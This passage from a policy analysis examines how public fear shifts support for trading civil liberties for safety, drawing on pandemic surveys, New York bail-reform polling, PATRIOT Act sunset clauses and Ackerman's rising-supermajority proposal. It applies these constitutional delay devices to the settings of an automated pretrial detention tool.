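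This may mean that frightened people valued privacy less, or only that they expected more deaths. Suppose a woman would accept phone tracking if it saved at least 50,000 lives. If she expects 100,000 deaths, the policy must save 50 of every 100. If she learns that 125,000 people will die, it must save only 40 of every 100. Her answer drops by 10, although she still requires the same number of lives saved for the same loss of privacy. The researchers also tested a version of the question that fixed the total number of deaths. Answers to the two versions correlated at 0.76, so the original wording captured much of the same attitude but not all of it.

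The most useful result for a policy system is that people's sensitivity to perceived health risk stayed relatively constant over time, even as their willingness to give up liberties changed. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) reported this in a working paper of the same title. The published version omits the claim from its abstract but keeps the finding in the text, with more months of data. More worried people were more willing to give up rights, by a similar amount in late 2020 as in spring. On average, one standard deviation more worry went with 11.1 points more willingness, ranging from 4.4 points in Singapore to 15.3 in the United States.

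This pattern is consistent with people keeping the same preferences and responding to a changing danger, but it doesn't prove that they did. If everyone had become 5 points less willing to give up a liberty at every level of fear, the difference between worried and calm people would have stayed the same. Alsan and colleagues state that they did not try to separate changes in perceived risk from changes in the risk at which people would give up a liberty. At 11.1 points per standard deviation, worry would have had to fall by about 0.8 standard deviations to account for a 9-point decline by itself. Some of the decline may have come from fatigue with lockdowns or second thoughts about the rights at stake.

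In Davis's panel after September 11, the correlation between concern about another attack and support for liberties weakened from −0.24 in the first round to −0.13 in the third. In the pandemic, a similar link held for ten months. One possible reason is that people could follow COVID-19 deaths in their own region every week, while hardly anyone could check how likely another terrorist attack was. The periods also differ, and ten months may be too short for the link to weaken. A rule that adjusts to danger is safer where the public and officials can see the same figures.

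Differences between groups persisted. People in the poorest quarter by income were 14 points less willing to sacrifice rights than people in the richest quarter. The less well-off remained less willing over the whole period in every country except Spain. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the disease hit Black communities harder, and the gap was wider among more worried people. Differences in health worries did not explain the gaps between income and education groups. A government that followed the average would have kept imposing more restrictions than its poorer citizens wanted.

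Information about rights can have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023, *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*) told some respondents how China and South Korea had restricted civil liberties to contain the virus. Those respondents became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently, but no more supportive of democratic procedures in general. Since facts about hospitals raised willingness to sacrifice rights and facts about surveillance lowered it, an agency that surveys the public in an emergency can influence the answers by choosing which true background facts to provide.

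### Bail reform in New York

In New York, legislators changed the bail law four times in just over four years. The 2019 reform stopped courts from setting money bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, even if a judge thought the defendant was likely to reoffend. In a risk tool, this rule would be a constraint that depends on the charge. The first amendments, in 2020, let judges set bail again for more charges. In 2022 legislators allowed bail for more repeat offences and let judges consider factors such as whether the defendant had used a gun. In 2023, for cases where bail was available, they dropped the requirement that judges choose the least restrictive way to get a defendant back to court.

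| Date | Law | Voters who thought the 2019 law good / bad for New York |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Legislature passes the reform | 55% / 38% |
| January 2020 | Reform takes effect | 37% / 49% |
| April 2020 | First amendments | – |
| March 2022 | – | 30% / 56% |
| April 2022 | Second amendments | 34% / 54% |
| May 2023 | Third amendments | – |

The first recorded change in opinion was also the largest. WAMC's *Poll* (2020) reports that the share who thought the bail reform law was good fell by 18 points between April 2019 and mid-January 2020, when the law had been in force for about two weeks. New Yorkers had read about particular defendants whom courts had released, but nobody could yet know whether released defendants were committing more crimes than before. Two years later opinion was even less favorable, so a council that dismissed the January poll as a brief reaction would have been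 wrong.

Treating that lasting opinion as a judgment on the reform's results would also have been a mistake. Siena College's *While NYers Strongly Support New Bail Law Changes* (2022) found that by April 2022 voters believed by more than two to one that the reform had increased crime. Crime statistics could not show whether it had, because murders rose by nearly 30% across the United States in 2020, including in states that had not changed their bail laws.

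Voters supported the 2022 bail amendments by 67% to 14%, but only 32% thought the changes would reduce crime, according to WGY's *Siena Poll* (2022). Another 38% expected no effect and 16% expected an increase. Even if all of that 32% supported the amendments, another 35% of voters supported them without expecting less crime. Some may have thought it unfair to release people accused of certain crimes, whatever the consequences, and others may have wanted judges to have more discretion. The 67% therefore does not measure how much liberty voters would give up for more safety.

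Good evidence on reoffending did not appear until March 2023, in a study by René Ropac and Michael Rempel of John Jay College. They compared people in New York City whom courts had to release under the reform with similar people who had faced bail or jail before it. Within two years, police had rearrested 44% of the people released under the reform and 50% of the earlier group. But they also found that release led to more rearrests among people with more serious charges and recent arrests. The pandemic changed both crime and policing between the two periods, which makes the comparison less certain.

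In a Siena poll of 802 registered voters later that month, a majority supported Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal to roll the reform back further (Stark-Miller, *Majority of New Yorkers support bail reform rollback*, 2023). The legislature passed the third set of amendments in May. In August 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to identify places that had largely ended cash bail for crimes it considered a threat to public safety, and to identify federal funds it might withhold from them.

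Two-year results for people released under the reform could not have been available before January 2022. Legislators passed the first amendments three months after the law took effect and the second before Ropac and Rempel published, so they could not use those results in either vote to decide which defendants to treat more strictly. The results partly supported both sides, favouring the original reform for most of the defendants it covered and stricter treatment for some people with recent arrests, whom the 2022 amendments had partly addressed.

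## Delays, expiry dates and supermajorities as safeguards against hasty change

After a shocking crime, a county may face pressure, as New York's legislators did, to change its detention rules before anyone can tell whether the public's fear will last. People who write constitutions have long dealt with this problem by delaying such changes, or by allowing them for a limited time and then requiring a new decision.

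### Madison's slower chamber

In March 1788, Madison argued in *Federalist, no. 63* that the proposed United States Senate would protect the people against their own "temporary errors and delusions". A passion or a false story could lead them to demand measures they would later regret. Madison thought that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail in the end, and he wanted a body that could delay a decision until it did. He cited Athens, whose citizens condemned a man to drink hemlock one day and voted him statues the next.

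Senators would serve for six years and members of the House for two, so a senator could oppose a popular measure and still have years for tempers to cool before the next election. Madison accepted that violent passions would spread less easily among people scattered over a large country than among people in a crowded city. But he added that the scattered population might also take longer to stop believing a false story once it had spread.

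His opponents feared that the Senate would become an aristocracy. Levinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution*, similarly complains that the Constitution's form of representation was meant to leave the people almost no direct power.

A slower chamber also helps only if its members do not share the public's mood. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1. Michaelsen (2006) notes in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security?* that Russell Feingold of Wisconsin cast the only vote against it. Two thirds of the senators were at least three years from their next election, but their long terms did not make the Senate more cautious than the House, where 66 members voted no.

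### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *The Constitution*, this lets voters take a position on the proposal and elect members who agree with them.

Sweden used the procedure in 2026 to trade some liberty for safety. In May the Riksdag voted to let ordinary laws restrict freedom of association for groups that commit serious crimes for gain. It confirmed the change on 11 November, after the September election, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The two votes were 175 days apart, although a proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before the election.

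Whether six months is long enough depends on how quickly a reaction fades. The imagined bombing raised support for bag searches from 40% to 60%. If that effect shrinks by a fifth each month, support is back to 45% after six months, and a second vote fails. If it shrinks by only a twentieth each month, support is still 55%, and the second vote confirms searches that will lose majority support eight months later. Holding more votes within the same six months would not help.

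An election is also an imprecise measure of public support for a single proposal. The same Swedish package made abortion a constitutional right and allowed the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship. Voters who wanted only one of these changes could not express that preference with their vote. The second vote showed that the new parliament still supported the package, but it was weaker evidence of public opinion on freedom of association.

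Sweden also lets a minority delay some laws that restrict rights. In March 2011 a sixth of the Riksdag's members delayed by a year a bill requiring telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 30 May 2013*. A European directive required the law, and 281 of the 349 members supported it, according to The Register's *Sweden postpones EU data retention directive, faces court, fines* (2011).

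The European court later fined Sweden €3 million for being late. Agence Europe's *Sweden ruled against* (2013) reports the court's concern that the lateness could affect the investigation of serious crime. But the deadline had been September 2007, so most of the lateness came before the minority acted. In April 2014 the same court struck down the directive for interfering too much with privacy. The minority's doubts proved well founded, but a one-year pause was too short to protect anyone until the ruling, because the Swedish measures were due to take effect in May 2012.

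### Sunset clauses and the PATRIOT Act

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It lets a government act at once without leaving the law in force by default.

The PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's powers of search and surveillance, is a good test of expiry dates. Most of it was permanent from the start, but Congress set sixteen of its surveillance sections to expire on 31 December 2005.

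| When | What happened to the sixteen sections |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | A Senate minority blocks a long renewal, and Congress begins passing short extensions |
| March 2006 | Congress makes fourteen sections permanent and extends two to the end of 2009 |
| 2009 to 2011 | Congress extends the two several times, finally to June 2015 |
| June 2015 | The two lapse briefly, then Congress restores them until December 2019 with new limits |
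| March 2020 | After one more short extension, the two expire |

One of the two remaining sections allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other allowed secret orders for business records. A third power, which Congress had added in 2004 for watching foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, expired at the same time. Investigators could still use all three in inquiries that had begun before the expiry.

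The expiry dates did not make these powers follow public opinion. In answers to Gallup's question about violating civil liberties, most of the reaction to September 11 had faded within a year, yet Congress made fourteen sections permanent in 2006 and kept the other two for more than eighteen years. But renewal isn't always a failure. Some of the fourteen sections made it easier for intelligence agents and criminal investigators to share information, which was needed regardless of public opinion.

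The expiry dates did give critics a chance to bargain. In 2015 Congress had to vote or lose the business-records power, and it used the vote to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But the government had been collecting those records under that power since 2006, and the public learned of it only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Voters who followed the renewals of 2010 and 2011 could not have known what Congress was renewing, which is the kind of secrecy Sagar warned about.

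### Why emergency powers outlast the mood

Politicians have reasons to keep an emergency power after the public has calmed down. The law professor David Cole (2004) argues in *The Priority of Morality* that they suffer more if another attack happens while they are in office than if they violate the rights of innocent people, especially when the victims are foreigners and the violations are secret. The people burdened by these powers seldom have enough influence to change this. Judges freed eleven of Cole's clients whom the government was holding on secret evidence, but he could not get Congress interested enough to help in any of those cases.

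Legislators also skip the reviews they have promised to hold. A 1976 law requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether each declared national emergency should continue. Cole reports that Congress had never done so as of 2004.

An emergency can continue even when most of the public disapproves of it. When President Trump declared one at the southern border in February 2019, 37% of Americans approved and 55% disapproved in a poll cited by Weitzman (2021). Both houses of Congress voted to end it, Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two thirds needed to override him. In practice, American law requires a supermajority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

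Agencies also build routines around a power, sometimes before anyone uses it. In 1950 Congress authorised the government to detain, in a future emergency, people considered dangerous. No president invoked the law, but the FBI used it to justify political spying and a list of people to detain. The list had 26,174 names by 1954 and later included Martin Luther King Jr. Congress did not repeal the law until 1971.

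### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed that each renewal of a state of emergency should need more votes than the last. Ackerman feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack would produce harsher laws that stayed in force. During an emergency, his plan would let the government detain suspects for a short time without the usual evidence, partly to reassure a frightened public.

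Suppose terrorists attack on 1 March, while a legislature of 100 members is away.

| Date | Support needed | Vote | Emergency lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None, the executive acts alone | – | 15 March |
| 15 March | Majority | 96–4 | 15 May |
| 15 May | 60% | 90–10 | 15 July |
| 15 July | 70% | 84–16 | 15 September |
| 15 September | 80% | 79–21 | It ends |

The last vote is Ackerman's own example. He expected the early votes to make the later ones easier, because a legislator who had twice supported the emergency could then oppose it without looking weak. He also expected a president who would need the opposition's votes for renewal to use the powers more carefully. To deal with secrecy, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents.

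A government might respond to a lost vote by declaring a new emergency the next day. A text in the Gifford Archives describes how emergency suspensions of the constitution became so frequent in Colombia that they replaced the rule of law as the norm. Ackerman would therefore lower the majority required for a new declaration only gradually after an emergency ends. For example, a declaration would need 80% support for two months, then 70%, then 60%, and finally a simple majority.

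The PATRIOT Act votes suggest that requiring a larger majority for each renewal can have more effect than an expiry date alone. In December 2005 the House approved the long renewal by 251 to 174, or 59%, short of even the 60% requirement. The comparison is rough, because Ackerman designed his rule for declared emergencies, and some members might have voted differently if the powers had depended on reaching 60%.

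### Cole's reply and the case for courts

Cole thought Ackerman's rule might well end emergencies on time, but that their length was not the main problem. By January 2004 the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its anti-terrorism campaign after September 11 and had found none of them to be involved with al Qaeda or the attacks. Prosecutors had charged three with terrorism-related crimes, and juries had acquitted two of them of those charges. Most of those detained in the first roundup went free within months.

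Ackerman's rule would have done little for them, since many such arrests happen in the first weeks, when the government needs either a simple majority or no vote at all. In Cole's view, the wrong was jailing people without real grounds for suspicion, which no schedule of votes can correct. He also pointed out that some measures, such as surveillance and cutting off terrorists' money, respond to a lasting danger and do not suit a time limit of a few months.

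He also asked why 21 members should be able to overrule 79. Ackerman assumed that the majority would be slow to give up its fear, but a minority can be in denial about a real threat. Al Qaeda, for example, was still dangerous more than two years after September 11.

Cole put more trust in courts. He admitted that judges often give way during a crisis, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the internment of Japanese Americans in 1944. But over time its rulings have banned punishment for subversive speech and for mere membership in a group, which makes it harder for later governments to use those methods. Courts must hear a detainee's claim, give reasons and follow precedent, while a legislature can ignore detainees. Sweden's minority had only been able to delay the country's data-retention law, but according to IP-Watch's *EU anti-terror data retention directive meeting resistance in EU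 courts* (2013), constitutional courts stopped Germany's in 2010 and annulled the Czech one in 2011.

Courts are better at checking whether the state has grounds to hold a particular person, but their rulings on a policy often come too late for the people it first affects. A detention tool therefore needs prompt hearings before a judge as well as time limits. Even a threshold that the council has renewed by a large majority should not decide a case without a hearing.

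### Settings for an automated system

A programmer could build each of these devices into a detention tool.

| Constitutional device | Setting in the tool |
|---|---|
| Slower chamber | A cap on how far the exchange rate may move in one review |
| Two votes with an election between them | A second review, at least a year later, before a change becomes permanent |
| Sunset clause | A temporary adjustment that ends on a fixed date |
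| Rising majorities | More council votes for each renewal of the adjustment |

The cap should apply to the exchange rate, the number of detentions that count as much as one crime, because threshold changes of the same size can change this rate by very different amounts. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 45% raises the rate from 2 to 2.2, while lowering it from 10% to 5% raises the rate from 10 to 20. A cap of five percentage points on the threshold would allow both changes, but a cap of one fifth on changes in the exchange rate would allow only the first.

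The second review tests whether a preference has lasted. If the two reviews support changes of different sizes in the same direction, the tool should adopt the smaller one, since both support at least that much.

For urgent cases, the tool needs a fast setting on top of the slow one:

threshold in use = standing threshold − temporary adjustment.

When the adjustment expires, the tool automatically returns to the standing threshold. Sweden has added a similar fast route to its constitution, which is slow to amend. Under the Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026), a qualified majority will be able to give the government special rule-making powers in a serious peacetime crisis.

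Changes that could cause irreversible harm should face a stricter test. An official can remove an ankle monitor but cannot undo a month in jail. The temporary setting could therefore extend monitoring quickly and leave jail to the slower procedure. This test should not always favour release, because a killing is also irreversible. A sudden rise in the threshold for jailing defendants who seem likely to kill should face the same delay as a sudden fall.

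These limits should not apply to factual corrections. If analysts find that the tool underestimates a defendant's risk, they should correct it immediately. The council should also choose the cap and the waiting periods in a quiet year, since a frightened council might set them too loosely.

### A threshold after a killing

Take the county whose council chose from a menu of bail policies, and suppose its standing threshold is 20%, or five detentions per crime. It jails 60 defendants a year. In March, a man whom a court had released with an estimated risk of 10% kills a shopkeeper. In the next poll, the median resident's preferred threshold falls from 20% to 8%. A tool that followed the poll would recommend jail for everyone at 10% risk, which would raise detentions from 60 to 160 a year and prevent ten more crimes. With the settings above, the county would respond more slowly:

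1. Analysts check whether the tool misjudged the man. They find that it ignored earlier threats, correct the error, and recalculate everyone's risk.
2. The county executive orders ankle monitors for one week for released defendants with a risk of 10% or more. The nine-member council extends the order for two months by eight votes to one.
3. The next renewal needs 60%, or six votes, and gets seven. The one after that needs 70%, or seven votes, and gets six. The order ends after a little over four months.
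4. A review in September finds that the median resident now prefers a threshold of 12%. A second review, a year later, finds a preference for 16%. The smaller change is from 20% to 16%, or from 5 detentions per crime to 6.25. The cap allows only 6, so the standing threshold becomes 16.7%.

The tool now recommends jail for defendants whose risk is between 16.7% and 20%, but still not for those at 10%. Residents got most of the change that both reviews supported, and the first month's fear did not lead the county to jail anyone.

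### What slowness costs

The delay allows more crime. In four months, about 33 defendants at 10% risk would come before the county's courts, and without any restraint they would commit about 3.3 serious crimes. If monitors prevent half of these, about 1.7 still happen. Jail would have prevented those, but the county would have had to detain all 33 defendants. Once the monitoring order ends, the county accepts about ten more crimes a year than it would at a threshold of 8%, and some of the victims may die.

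If the killing was the start of a real crime wave, updated risk estimates will capture part of it, but not a danger too new to show up in the data. The temporary setting then has to address that danger, and Cole's objection applies, because three council members can end a measure that the other six think necessary. The council could require fewer votes for renewal whenever measured danger rises, but it would then depend on whoever measures the danger.

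Delay also favours whatever rule is already in place, even a bad one. Suppose an earlier panic left the county with a threshold of 5%, or 20 detentions per crime prevented, and residents now calmly prefer 20%. If the exchange rate can fall by only a fifth at each annual review, the change takes seven reviews. The 100 defendants a year with a 10% risk would keep going to jail until the fourth review. The council could allow faster moves towards liberty than away from it, but it would need to defend that choice as another judgment about how much liberty matters compared with safety.

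In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson raised the broader objection that the earth belongs to the living, so past majorities should not rule present ones. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any given time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because those who benefit from a law can obstruct its repeal. Madison replied that some acts, such as borrowing to pay for a war, also benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would make every law uncertain as its end approached.

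Defenders of constitutional limits often compare a people to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Waldron rejected the comparison in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would overpower his judgment, but citizens who want to change a rule about rights may be calm and disagree with the people who wrote it. In that case, the rule is one side's victory over the other, so it is misleading to call it self-control.

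Waldron's point counts more against a permanent supermajority than against a delay, because after a delay the present majority can still decide. Sweden's one-year postponement left the majority free to pass its law. From April 2027, however, the second vote on a constitutional amendment will need two thirds of the Riksdag's members, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). This will let 117 of the 349 members block a change indefinitely. At least 243 members voted for the new rule, so it met its own two-thirds requirement, but that does not answer the objection of a later majority that disagrees with it.

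A county can avoid most of this problem by requiring supermajorities only to renew temporary measures and letting an ordinary majority change the standing threshold after the waiting period. It can also adopt Jefferson's remedy of making the standing threshold expire every four years. If the council doesn't renew it, the tool stops making recommendations and judges decide alone. They would probably treat similar defendants differently, as Madison's worry about uncertainty suggests, but the council could end that period at any time by an ordinary majority vote.
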